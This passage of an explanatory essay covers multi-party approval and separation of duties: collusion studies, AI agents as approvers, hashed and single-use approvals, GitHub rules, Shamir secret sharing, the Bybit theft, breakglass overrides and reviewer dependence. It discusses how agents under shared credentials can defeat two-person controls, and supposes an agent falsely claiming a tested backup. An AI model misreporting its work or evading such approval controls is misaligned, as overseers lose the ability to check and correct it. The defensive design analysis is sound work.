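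Lying decreased when the two players no longer gained equally from a match, and it made little difference whose payment the experimenters changed. This suggests that a second person is a better safeguard when the two do not gain from the same outcome. Two clerks who share a bonus for the number of payments processed are a weak control on each other, even if the software requires both of them.

People may find collusion attractive partly because they share the blame. *Easier Together* (2024) compared bribery with embezzlement in games that had the same outcomes, and found people more willing to take part in a bribe, which needs a partner, than to embezzle alone. In *Partners in Crime*, Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017) likewise found that two people acting together were willing to behave more antisocially than one person acting alone. In *Collaborative dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021)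 pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants. Leib later wrote in Scientific American that dishonesty spread from one partner to the other, but that groups were more honest when they believed their lies harmed someone.

In most of these games, the experimenter paired the players, so no one had to find an accomplice. Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely (2024) began with the example of a bank cashier who wants to steal but, under the four-eyes principle, has to find a colleague willing to help. The cashier could lose the job by asking the wrong person, a risk that players in the die game did not face. The experiments are therefore better evidence about two people who already trust each other than about two strangers in a bank. A firm can take advantage of this risk by pairing employees at random, as Clark and Wilson suggested.

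### When an AI agent counts as a separate party

In these rules, p is a person, but a computer compares accounts. Simon and Zurko therefore wanted administrators to group all the accounts belonging to one user, so that the system would separate duties between people. AI agents make this grouping more important, because an engineer can now create extra accounts that act on their own.

An agent that uses its operator's credentials is not a second party, whether it requests an action or approves one. In the online shop whose agent proposed to merge customer records, an engineer might let the agent work under the engineer's own login. The system would then record the engineer as the requester and, under the dynamic rule, correctly refuse the engineer's approval. But the agent could also use the login to approve a colleague's request, and the log would show the engineer's approval even though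 no human had given it.

Giving the agent its own account makes the log clearer, but a dishonest engineer could then have the agent file a request and approve it themselves. The software would accept this because the two names differ. The same problem arises if the engineer runs one agent to write changes and another to approve them. The second agent might catch some of the first one's errors, unless both miss the same ones, but one person can still instruct both.

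The safety check that Li and colleagues defined can deal with this if the firm counts an agent's permissions as belonging to everyone who controls the agent:

- Effective permissions of person p = p's own permissions + the permissions of every agent that p can instruct or alter.

The firm then checks whether any group of k − 1 people has all the effective permissions needed to complete the task. If Alice holds only the Warehouse role but runs an agent with the Finance role, she can both confirm goods and authorise payment, so she and Bob can again complete the purchase between them.

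People can control an automated system by changing it as well as by giving it instructions. For payments approved by programs rather than people, Sandhu wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue each payment, with no programmer able to modify all three. Sandhu rejected the argument that a single program could do all three steps as long as its programmer did not also run it. The equivalent for AI agents is to restrict who can change each agent's standing instructions, tools and code. A firm that wants two parties to every change needs a stricter version, in which nobody can alter both the agent that requests and the agent that approves.

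Two agents can count as two parties for preventing fraud if different people control them. Even then, an administrator who can reconfigure every agent in the company is a single point of failure, and so is anyone who can edit a document that both agents rely on.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification for storing shared documents that AI agents consult, such as a purchasing policy. In the specification's governed mode, agents can use a new version of a document only after a reviewer other than its author has approved it. The server enforces this rule, so nobody can bypass it by tampering with the software on their own computer. The rule is off by default because a person working alone would have nobody else to approve their changes.

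ContextNest typically identifies authors and reviewers by e-mail address. Sulpovar and colleagues leave the identity of agents and the authority that people delegate to them for future work. An engineer whose agent has its own address and the reviewer role could therefore write a policy and have the agent approve it. To prevent that, the company would have to keep its own record of who controls each account and check that record before accepting an approval.

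## How multi-party approval works, and which changes should need it

### From request to execution

Two of five engineers must agree before the online shop's agent can merge 12,000 pairs of customer records. Software has to find two engineers, show them the request, record their answers, and make sure the agent runs only the merge they approved.

The software usually finds approvers by looking up who already has the necessary access. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a tool that does this for Google's cloud services. When an engineer asks for temporary use of a powerful role, the tool lists colleagues eligible for the same role on the same resource, and the engineer picks one to approve the request. This is convenient, but it lets the engineer pick whoever is least likely to question the request. Choosing approvers at random, as Clark and Wilson suggested, would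 prevent that.

An approver must be free to refuse. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a guide based on Google's practice, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn that an engineer may be reluctant to turn down a manager, or anyone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals.

An approver who sees only the question "Allow this action?" has little to judge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how to control what agents may do, recommends showing the operation, the system it will act on, the exact values, the kinds of data involved, the authority the agent has been given, and the sources that influenced the request. The approver should be able to approve once, narrow the request, edit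 it or refuse. For the merge, the sources that influenced the request may be the most useful item. If the agent proposed the merge after reading a customer's e-mail, and no engineer had asked for a clean-up, the approver has reason to look more closely.

JIT Access puts Alice's request into a signed token, a small file that lists her, Bob, the role, the resource and the reason. The signature reveals any later change, and the token expires after some hours. Expiry matters because the reason for an approval can disappear. Surapani and colleagues point out that permission valid at the first step of an agent's task may no longer be valid at the fiftieth, if the user has since changed the instructions or the task is already complete.

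Just before the merge runs, the deployment service should check that:

- the approvals come from two different eligible people, neither of whom made the request;
- they cover exactly the content that is about to run;
- they have not expired, and nobody has withdrawn them;
- no earlier run has already used them.

The agent cannot be trusted to make these checks itself. Surapani and colleagues argue that instructions and training make a model propose forbidden actions less often, but cannot guarantee that it never will. They want an independent program between the agent and the live system that can refuse the action.

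### Approving exact content, once

A common way to tie an approval to its content is with a hash, a short code computed from the full text of the request. Changing a single character changes the hash. The engineers' approvals include the hash, and the deployment service recomputes it from the command it is about to run. If the two hashes differ, the service does not run the command.

European payment rules similarly require the code that authorises an electronic payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and the code becomes invalid if either changes, as *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) explains. For cryptocurrency transfers, the paper proposes also limiting each approval to a single use and capping the total with a running budget.

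Limiting each approval to a single use protects against accidental errors as well as theft. Suppose two engineers approve a $200 refund and the agent sends it, but the confirmation gets lost on the network, so the agent tries again. If the approval is still valid, the customer receives $400. The service therefore has to mark the approval as used before it starts the payment, and treat a retry as the same payment.

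The same command can have a different effect if the data changes after approval. "Merge every pair of records with the same e-mail address" might match 12,000 pairs on Monday, when the engineers review it, and 15,000 on Wednesday, when it runs. The hash would match on both days, but the engineers never saw the additional 3,000 pairs. It is safer for them to approve a list of the records, and for the service to stop if any of those records has changed since. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have the same problem over much shorter periods. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that a short delay between checking the screen and clicking can be enough for the click to land on something else.

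Sometimes nobody can know the exact content in advance. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The user can approve a limit, such as one ticket to Tokyo on that date for at most $1,500, and the payment system can check that an $847 charge is within it. The user must still trust the agent on everything the limit leaves open, including whether $847 was the cheapest fare.

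Software teams have detailed rules for changes made after approval. On GitHub, a website for storing and reviewing code, a proposed change is called a pull request. A team can protect its main copy of the code by requiring a set number of approvals before anyone can merge a pull request. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that the site records the exact differences a reviewer approved. If the team turns on the relevant setting, any later edit that alters those differences cancels the approval. An approval can also lapse because the main code has changed, since the same edit may then do something different.

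If a code repository doesn't require re-approval after new changes, a programmer can get harmless code approved and then add something else. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, warns of a "just-in-time attack" in which someone adds dangerous code shortly before the merge. A well-meant last correction that contains a bug is probably more common.

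Cancelling every approval after every edit is tiresome when a large change needs many reviewers, so GitHub offers a lighter rule. Older approvals stand, but someone other than the person who made the latest edit must approve it. Suppose Ann's change needs two approvals, and she adds ten lines after Ben and Cara approve it. The stricter rule requires both to approve again, while the lighter rule is satisfied if Ben alone does, so only one person has checked the new lines. GitHub recommends the stricter rule to teams worried about someone slipping unapproved code into an approved request.

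A system can also wrongly count an approval of one request toward another. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), the site used to combine approvals across pull requests, which let users merge code into a protected branch without an approved request. Each approval now counts only toward the pull request the reviewer approved.

### Three ways to require k approvals

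GitHub enforces its rule with a policy check, a program that counts the recorded approvals and blocks the action until there are enough. Google does the same for access to its live systems. Google said in June 2024 that an engineer who needs special access gives a business reason, a colleague approves, and the access usually lasts less than a day. Otherwise, staff work through programs that run only a fixed set of commands. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, run without approval, but deleting files can require a second person's approval.

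At Google, a colleague can approve either a specific operation, such as a deletion, or an engineer's access for a period, such as a day. Someone who approves an operation knows what will happen, while someone who approves access agrees to every command the engineer might type in that time. Barrett and colleagues recommend approving narrow, well-defined operations where possible and keeping access approvals for unusual work.

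A policy check is easy to adjust, so anyone who controls the policy can weaken the check. GitHub's branch rules do not apply to administrators by default, although a team can change this. An administrator could also lower the required number of approvals from two to zero, make a change and then restore the rule. Changes to the approval rules therefore need approval too.

Digital signatures let the machine that carries out an action check the approvals itself instead of trusting the approval system's count. Each approver has a private key, which is a secret number, and uses it to compute a signature from the exact message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing the message makes the signature invalid. If the deployment service checks two engineers' signatures, an intruder who takes over the approval website cannot forge their approval, but one who steals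 enough keys still can. In the June 2022 theft of $100 million from Harmony Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks, attackers obtained the keys of two of the five signers, according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026).

The third method splits one secret, such as the code to a safe or the key that signs company cheques, among several holders so that any k of them can reconstruct it. Doing this with physical locks quickly becomes impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

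Shamir used geometry instead of locks. To split a secret so that any two of three people can recover it, his method uses a line that has a random slope and crosses the vertical axis at the secret. Each person receives the line's height at a different place. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person can't, because a single point doesn't determine the line's slope.

With ordinary numbers, one share can still reveal something about the secret. If the slope is always positive, for example, the secret must be smaller than every share. Shamir therefore calculated modulo a prime number, which means dividing every result by the prime and keeping only the remainder. The prime has to be larger than both the secret and the number of shares.

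Take 7 as the secret, 11 as the prime and 3 as the random slope. The line is q(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11), which gives three shares:

- Person 1 receives 7 + 3 = 10.
- Person 2 receives 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2.
- Person 3 receives 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

Persons 1 and 3 can now recover the secret. From Person 1's point to Person 3's, the line changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. That change took two steps, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Going back one step from Person 1's share of 10 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

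Person 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Each possible secret fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so Person 1 has learned nothing about the secret. A real key is a far larger number, but the arithmetic is the same. To require three people instead of two, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. To require k people, it uses a polynomial of degree k − 1.

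In the 2-of-3 scheme, the owner can still recover the secret after losing any one share, and a thief who steals only one share can't learn it. The owner can also replace all the shares by choosing a new slope and keeping the same secret. A share stolen before the change can't then be combined with one stolen afterwards to reveal the secret. Shamir showed how to give more senior people more weight, by issuing them more shares. If signing a cheque takes three shares, a company could give its president three, each vice-president two and every other executive one.

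Splitting a key among several people controls who can use it, but does not by itself limit what they do with it. In Shamir's example, three executives insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the company's signature key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. If someone has tampered with the machine, it can keep the key and sign any number of cheques. Later methods let the holders produce a joint signature without ever rebuilding the key.

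| Method | What the approvals cover | Who could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check | Whatever the software records, from one edit to a day's access | Anyone who can change the policy or the records |
| Separate signatures | One exact message | Anyone who has k keys or can mislead k signers |
| Split secret | Use of the key | Anyone who has k shares or controls the machine that rebuilds the key |

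All three methods count approvals, and a plain count ignores refusals. Under a 2-of-5 rule, a requester turned down by three engineers can still ask the other two. Blocking an action takes n − k + 1 people, which here is four. Shamir treated the number needed to block as a deliberate choice, since giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. GitHub lets certain reviewers block a pull request until they approve it, but if such a reviewer is unavailable, anyone with permission to edit the code can dismiss the objection. At a minimum, the software should show each new approver the names of those who have already refused and their reasons.

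### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean government. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction, and those people signed this one.

According to Bybit (2025), the company was making a scheduled transfer from its cold wallet, which it keeps offline, to a hot wallet connected to the internet. The signers, who believed they were approving this transfer, used a web page supplied by another company, Safe. Attackers had broken into the computer of one of Safe's developers and altered the page so that it showed the signers a legitimate transaction while asking them to sign a different one. That transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one belonging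 to the attackers.

The signatures were genuine and the cryptography worked. More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page. Surapani and colleagues point out that it is easy to prove that a key's holder signed a message, but proving that the holder understood and intended its effect is an unsolved problem. The officers who received the false warning of a Soviet attack in 1979 were better placed because they had an independent check.

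*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* notes that specialists had audited the wallet's program but not the page where signers approved transactions. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) also found too little independent verification of what the signers were approving, and no live monitoring that might have flagged an unusual approval.

A second display helps only if it decodes the message independently. For example, one signer could use the web page while another copies the raw message to a separate device that uses different software to translate it into plain words. If the second device only displays a description sent by the same website, it will show the same false description. Barrett and colleagues describe a related weakness at large companies, where all the approvers use the same type of centrally managed computer. An attacker who can break into one can probably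 break into several. Their remedy for very risky operations is an extra confirmation on a specially secured phone.

Software could also have checked what type of transaction this was. Replacing the program that guards the money is a different operation from moving the money, and a company rarely needs to do it. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* proposes that each signing machine independently decode the message and refuse anything except an ordinary withdrawal, a check that does not depend on a person noticing a discrepancy. Changes to the wallet itself would go through a separate procedure.

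### Which changes to gate

Nobody can carefully review every action of a busy agent, and people who see too many requests begin to approve them out of habit. An organisation therefore has to choose which actions wait for approval. It can base this choice on how easily someone could undo the action, how much it affects, how sensitive the data or system is, and how often it happens.

Whether the shop can undo a change depends on timing as well as technology. It can restore merged records from a backup, but only while it keeps the backup and before customers place new orders on the merged accounts. It can correct a wrong price on the website in a minute, but that does not reverse sales already made at that price. It cannot recall an e-mail sent to 12,000 customers.

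An action's reach is hard to judge from how it looks. Chen and colleagues point out that two ways of acting on a computer can appear equally powerful but differ greatly in how much damage they can do and how easily someone can reverse it. A mouse click may confirm the deletion of a database, while a typed command that looks more alarming may only list some files. The approval rule should therefore depend on an action's effect. Software outside the agent should classify that effect, because an agent that has misunderstood a task will probably misjudge its risk too.

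Reading data can be sensitive, as well as changing it. Barrett and colleagues suggest classing data as public, sensitive or highly sensitive, and treating read access, write access and control of the underlying machines separately. In their example, nobody has permanent access to highly sensitive data. The security controls themselves also belong in the highly sensitive class. *Multi-party Approval*, documentation from the database hosting company Snowflake, describes how an intruder with one administrator's account could turn off the extra login check or disable the customer's encryption keys, which could make all the data unreadable. Snowflake lets customers require a second administrator's approval for such operations.

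High volume is a reason to use automatic limits instead of individual approvals, as with Knight's trades. The limit has to apply to the total amount. If the shop's agent may issue refunds under $50 without asking, it can issue a thousand refunds of $49 and lose the shop $49,000. A daily cap of $2,000, with approval needed to exceed it, would stop the agent after 40 of these refunds. Combinations of information are harder to limit. An agent that may read a calendar, a mailbox and a list of contacts can deduce things that none of them reveals alone, and Surapani and colleagues found no existing mechanism that limits such deductions according to the task.

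Surapani and colleagues recommend three levels of control. An agent may carry out low-risk reading with narrow permissions and a log. Medium-risk operations go through an automatic check at the system that holds the data. A person must approve external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and the installation of software on live systems. They drew this proposal from the literature and did not measure how many errors it would prevent. It asks for one person's approval, so an organisation still has to decide which of those actions need two.

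Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, gives a similar list in its framework for AI agents. It asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and anything outside limits set by the user. Unusual behaviour is a useful addition because a usually harmless type of action can still be suspicious. For example, if a shop agent normally edits ten product descriptions a day, someone should probably check the reason before it edits 4,000 overnight.

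### Comparing the loss avoided with the cost

For a type of action that happens often, the shop can estimate whether approval is worth the trouble. Approval pays for itself when

h × c × L > r + d + (1 − h) × f × b

On the left, h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the reviewer's catch rate, and L is the average loss from a harmful request that goes through. On the right, r is the cost of one review and d is the cost of waiting for it. In the last term, f is the rate of false blocks and b is the cost of each one.

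Suppose the 1,000 requests in the earlier example, 20 of them harmful, arrive in one month, and the same engineer reviews them all. The engineer catches 75% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. Each review takes ten minutes of the engineer's time, worth $15, and the wait costs another $5. Each false block costs $100 in extra work. Of the requests, 900 are small edits, such as corrections to product descriptions, and 12 of these would each do $100 of harm. The other 100 are deletions and merges, and 8 of these would each do $5,000 of harm.

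| | 900 small edits | 100 deletions and merges | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | $900 | $30,000 | $30,900 |
| Reviews and waiting | $18,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| False blocks | $4,440 | $460 | $4,900 |
| Net benefit | −$21,540 | $27,540 | $6,000 |

The shop would gain a net $27,540 a month by reviewing only the deletions and merges, compared with $6,000 by reviewing everything. Reviewing the edits takes up nine-tenths of the engineer's time and prevents only $900 of damage. The gap may be wider in practice, because an engineer who reads 1,000 requests a month is unlikely to catch as many of the bad ones as an engineer who reads 100.

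The engineer still misses 2 of the 8 harmful deletions and merges each month, which costs $10,000. A second engineer who reviews whatever the first has approved would cost about $2,200 a month at the same rates. The second review would pay for itself if it stopped at least one more harmful request every two months. That depends on how often both engineers miss the same error.

Rare disasters need separate treatment, because a few months of records may contain none. If one request in 10,000 would destroy $5 million of data, the expected loss is $500 per request, far more than the $25 or so that a review costs. The one-in-10,000 estimate will be little better than a guess, but an organisation can reasonably require sign-off for actions that could do this much damage, even if it has never seen one go wrong.

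A common proposal is to relax approval as an agent proves reliable. By the same figures, approval for deletions and merges stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 1 request in 150 is harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, the shop would need to see about 450 harmless requests in a row, which would take four and a half months. A new version of the underlying model could behave differently, so the shop would have to start counting again.

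### Emergency override

Whether approval is worth requiring also depends on the cost of delay. A delay that normally costs $5 can cost $50,000 if the website is down and the only engineer awake cannot restart it without a colleague's agreement. The approval system itself may also have failed. Barrett and colleagues describe a faulty update that makes the system reject everyone's requests, including those of the people who could repair it. They recommend an emergency override, which they call "breakglass" after fire alarms kept behind glass.

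An emergency override can still require a second person's approval. For its most critical services, Google requires a colleague to approve such an override, and the engineer must also cite an emergency that is in progress. Barrett and colleagues describe this kind of approval as a fast way to respond to an incident, since two people can agree to skip the usual code review without either having sole control. Google makes one exception, for when it has locked itself out. It keeps the keys for that case offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records everything the person using them types.

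Barrett and colleagues would restrict the emergency override to the team responsible for keeping the service running. Some overrides should work only from specific rooms with extra physical security. The team also has to test the mechanism regularly, because a fault may otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency.

A record that an engineer opened a session with full control at 3.10 a.m. does not show what the engineer did there. Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can easily defeat many tools that record the commands in a session, and that even a complete transcript may be difficult to follow. They therefore prefer emergency tools that perform specific operations, each of which leaves a clear log entry. They also recommend attaching a ticket or case number to each use, so that a program can check whether the records the engineer opened belonged to the customer with the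 problem.

At Google, a team might review the past week's overrides at its regular meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice if a colleague keeps opening something they don't need. A central security team looks for patterns across the company, since an intruder who moves between teams may leave only one or two odd events in each. For the most critical services, overrides are rare enough that security staff examine every one.

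If people routinely use the override, the rule protects very little. Suppose 40 of the shop's 100 monthly deletions and merges go through the override because it is quicker. If the harmful requests are spread evenly, the engineer reviews only 60% of them and catches 75% of those, so the overall catch rate falls to 45%. But a thief will use the override every time, and one more entry among 40 routine ones attracts no attention. Barrett and colleagues warn that reviews can then become rubber stamps.

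Exceptional access can outlast the need for it, as happened at Google. Engineers used to administer the company's servers by logging in and typing commands, which gave them wide powers and left records that were hard to audit. New software later made this unnecessary for most staff, but they kept the access, partly for debugging and teaching and partly in case of a disaster. Google first logged and monitored its use. It then studied why people used it, built narrow tools for the recurring jobs, and removed direct access for most staff. Barrett and colleagues likewise conclude that if people keep needing an override for a particular task, the organisation should provide a safe, ordinary way to do it.

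## How much protection a second approver adds

A second engineer at the online shop adds protection only by stopping harmful requests that the first approved, so the added protection depends on how often both miss the same ones.

### When misses are independent

Suppose each of two reviewers, working alone, misses 20% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of whatever got past the first, so both miss 20% × 20% = 4%. A third such reviewer would reduce this to 0.8%.

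But misses are often dependent even when the reviewers never meet, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of the harmful changes are obvious enough that everyone catches them, and that each reviewer independently misses 40% of the other half. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but both miss 40% × 40% = 16% of the hard half. That is 8% of all harmful changes, twice the 4% that both would miss if their misses were independent overall.

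### The five levels of dependence in THERP

Nuclear engineers faced this problem when estimating how often operators' mistakes would disable a safety system. One of their most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They thought it "most unusual" for one person's errors to be fully independent of the checker's. They also considered complete dependence between two people unusual, though less so.

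An analyst using THERP picks one of five levels of dependence between the two reviewers. That level and N, the second reviewer's miss rate when working alone, determine how often the second reviewer misses a change that the first has missed. In the last two columns, N and the first reviewer's miss rate are both 0.2.

| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | For N = 0.2 | Both miss |
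|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31.4% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

All five follow one formula, a + (1 − a)N, where a is the degree of dependence (0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1). This is equivalent to assuming that the second reviewer always repeats the first reviewer's miss in a share a of cases and works independently in the rest.

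Under high dependence, more care by the second reviewer helps little. Halving N from 20% to 10% only reduces the chance that the second reviewer misses a change the first has missed from 60% to 55%. Dependence also raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the reviewers are good. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1 change in 100 would both miss 1 in 10,000, but with high dependence this rises to about 1 in 200.

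The shop's first engineer misses 2 of the 8 harmful deletions and merges each month, a miss rate of 25%. An equally good and independent colleague would stop 1.5 of those 2 on average, and a highly dependent colleague would stop 0.75. At the costs given earlier, the second review must stop about 0.45 a month to cover its cost, so it is worth having until the degree of dependence reaches about 70%.

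The analyst has to judge which level of dependence applies. Swain and Guttmann advised assuming more dependence when two actions are close together in time or space, and when the people are alike in status, training and responsibility. All of these factors suggest more dependence between two engineers on the same team who read the same request a few minutes apart. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher.

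The level of dependence also varies with the kind of error, as in the handbook's example of a tax return. If a customer gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses, the firm has nothing to compare it with and will repeat the error, so dependence is complete. If the customer and the firm each prepare a return separately, their arithmetic errors are independent. Someone who checks their own addition by repeating it in the same order has a high chance of repeating a slip. Adding the column from the bottom up reduces the dependence to a low level, but they may still misread the same 3 as an 8. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic practically independent, but the person will probably still misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

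In the same way, the shop's two engineers might spot a typing error in the agent's command almost independently of each other. But their judgments would be completely dependent on each other if the agent wrongly stated that it had a tested backup and neither could check.

### Where the formulas came from

Swain and Guttmann chose the 5%, 14% and 50% in THERP because they gave believable answers at the error rates expected in nuclear plants. They did not derive the values from measurements, and called them interim. They had tried spacing the levels evenly, at about 25%, 50% and 75%, but the step from zero to low dependence was too large. For two tasks that each go wrong 1 time in 100, it would have raised the estimated rate of double errors from 1 in 10,000 to about 26 in 10,000. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it gave double-error rates so low that analysts would often have underestimated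 human error.

The chapter mainly covered several tasks done by one person, not one person checking another. It also left out negative dependence, where a failure on one task makes a failure on the next less likely. Swain and Guttmann thought this was rare in nuclear plants, where people cooperate, but said it can happen between rivals. Clark and Wilson were trying to get some of this benefit when they preferred to divide a task among people with conflicting motives.

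Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, acknowledged a "dearth" of data on human error rates. Most of the handbook's estimates were extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and its uncertainty margins were based on judgment. The method also covers only honest mistakes, not collusion, which makes two approvers completely dependent however different their training.

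Analysts were still using the formulas unchanged more than four decades later, when Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, tried to put measurements behind them. Their data came from student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. Professional operators had also used simplified simulators of this kind, but rarely made mistakes. For each pair of actions, Yang and Park took the students who failed the first action and calculated what share of them also failed the second. If that share is q, then

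a = (q − N) / (1 − N)

They could not get N from the experiment, because earlier actions might already have affected every action in it. They instead used 0.001, a standard value from another reliability method.

For eight pairs of actions, the estimated degree of dependence was 20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 53%, 53%, 100% and 100%. All are above THERP's moderate level, and half are above its high level. If two approvers were as dependent as the middle of this range, the second would catch roughly half as many of the first one's misses as if they were independent.

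But the estimates are very rough. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and in each pair only one or two students failed both actions. In the pair with the lowest estimate, a third of the students failed the first action and one of 15 failed both, so one more double failure would have raised the estimate from 20% to 40%. All eight pairs had at least one double failure. A pair with none would have had an estimate of zero, so the list may overstate typical dependence. The same student also performed both actions, which probably makes the failures more closely related than if two different people had performed them.

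Yang and Park also tested six factors that might affect the strength of dependence. In a preliminary regression, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the control display, and about 40 points lower when they were different types of task. Unexpectedly, it was 28 points higher when the actions called for different mental activities, such as reading an instrument and then planning a response. Yang and Park suggested that such actions may be successive phases of a single job. Together, the six factors explained a little over a third of the variation in dependence.

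### Common-cause failure

In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in flight, and shrapnel cut all three of the separate hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. Its makers had considered a failure of all three impossible. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the DC-10's hydraulic lines as the classic case of a common-cause failure, in which a single event or condition defeats several safeguards at once.

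People's mistakes can have a common cause too. Swain and Guttmann considered a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If the technician got each instrument wrong 1 time in 100, and the mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong 1 time in a million. But suppose that 1 time in 100 the technician sets up the test equipment wrongly. The first instrument then appears to need adjusting, and the technician adjusts it to a wrong value. When the second also appears to need adjusting, Swain and Guttmann estimated that 9 technicians in 10 would become suspicious and recheck the equipment. The tenth would get all three wrong, so all three would be wrong 1 time in 1,000.

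The same reasoning applies to approvers who read the same description of a change. Let s be the share of harmful changes that nobody could recognise from that description, and m each reviewer's miss rate for the others. If the reviewers are otherwise independent, the share that gets past k of them is

s + (1 − s) × m^k

Suppose s is 10% and m is 11.1%, so that one reviewer alone misses 20%, as before. Two reviewers miss 11.1%, three miss 10.1%, and adding more can never bring the figure below 10%. For two people, this is close to THERP's figure for high dependence. For more people, THERP's estimates are too low, because they treat each person's chance of error as depending only on the previous person. With high dependence at every step, only 2.6% of harmful changes would get past five reviewers. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that this simplification was "not entirely valid".

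In the Bybit theft, s was effectively 100% for every signer who relied on the altered web page.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures with a common external cause from cascading failures, where one failure causes the next. Among approvers, a cascade occurs when the second sees the first one's signature and stops checking the request. Hiding the first decision until the second person has made their own would prevent this, but both could still be misled by the same false description. To catch that error, one of them needs a different source of information, such as the customer records.

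*On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* proposes a way for engineers to work out how much redundancy is worth having, given how common shared failures are and how much each extra component costs. In the example above, a third reviewer would stop only one more harmful change in 100. Giving the second reviewer a way to recognise half of the changes that the description conceals would help more, reducing the share that the pair misses from 11% to about 6%.

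### False blocks and choosing among approvers

Every approver can also refuse a sound change. If two independent approvers each refuse 5% of sound changes, both approve a sound change 95% × 95% = 90.25% of the time. Requiring both approvals therefore raises the share of sound changes blocked from 5% to 9.75%.

Suppose these reviewers, who each miss 20% of harmful requests, receive 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. Adding the second reviewer stops about 3 more harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 47 more sound ones.

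Dependence lowers the number of false blocks, because people with the same habits tend to refuse the same sound changes. Swain and Guttmann observed that dependence makes failure more likely where one success is enough, and less likely where every step has to go right. One alert reviewer is enough to stop a harmful change, but both must approve a sound one. At 50% dependence for both kinds of mistake, the second reviewer would stop 1.6 more harmful requests and wrongly refuse 23 more sound ones. The shop would spend the same reviewing time as before and get half the extra protection.

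These figures assume that the two approvers are fixed in advance and that either can stop the change. Many systems instead let a requester ask anyone in a pool. Suppose any two approvals from a pool of five are enough, and the requester keeps asking until two people agree. A harmful change is then blocked only if none or one of the five would approve it, which has a probability of 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 73.7%. The change gets through the other 26.3% of the time, compared with 20% for a single named approver.

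| Rule | Harmful changes that get through | Sound changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 20% | 5% |
| Two named people, both must agree | 4% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Any two of five | 26.3% | Less than 0.01% |

Requiring two approvals out of five almost never blocks a sound change, which may be why people like the rule. Requiring three gives far better protection and still blocks very few sound changes, but it takes more people's time.

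A requester who knows the approvers can do better still. Suppose two of the five each pass half of all harmful changes and the other three pass none, so the average is still 20%. A requester who asks only the two lenient approvers will get a harmful change through 25% of the time. If the software picks two approvers at random and treats a refusal as final, it will pick the lenient pair 1 time in 10, and only 2.5% of harmful changes will get through.

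### Whether extra people can reduce safety

So far, requiring a second approver has never let more harmful changes through than requiring only one. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can increase risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce, and described three ways this could happen.

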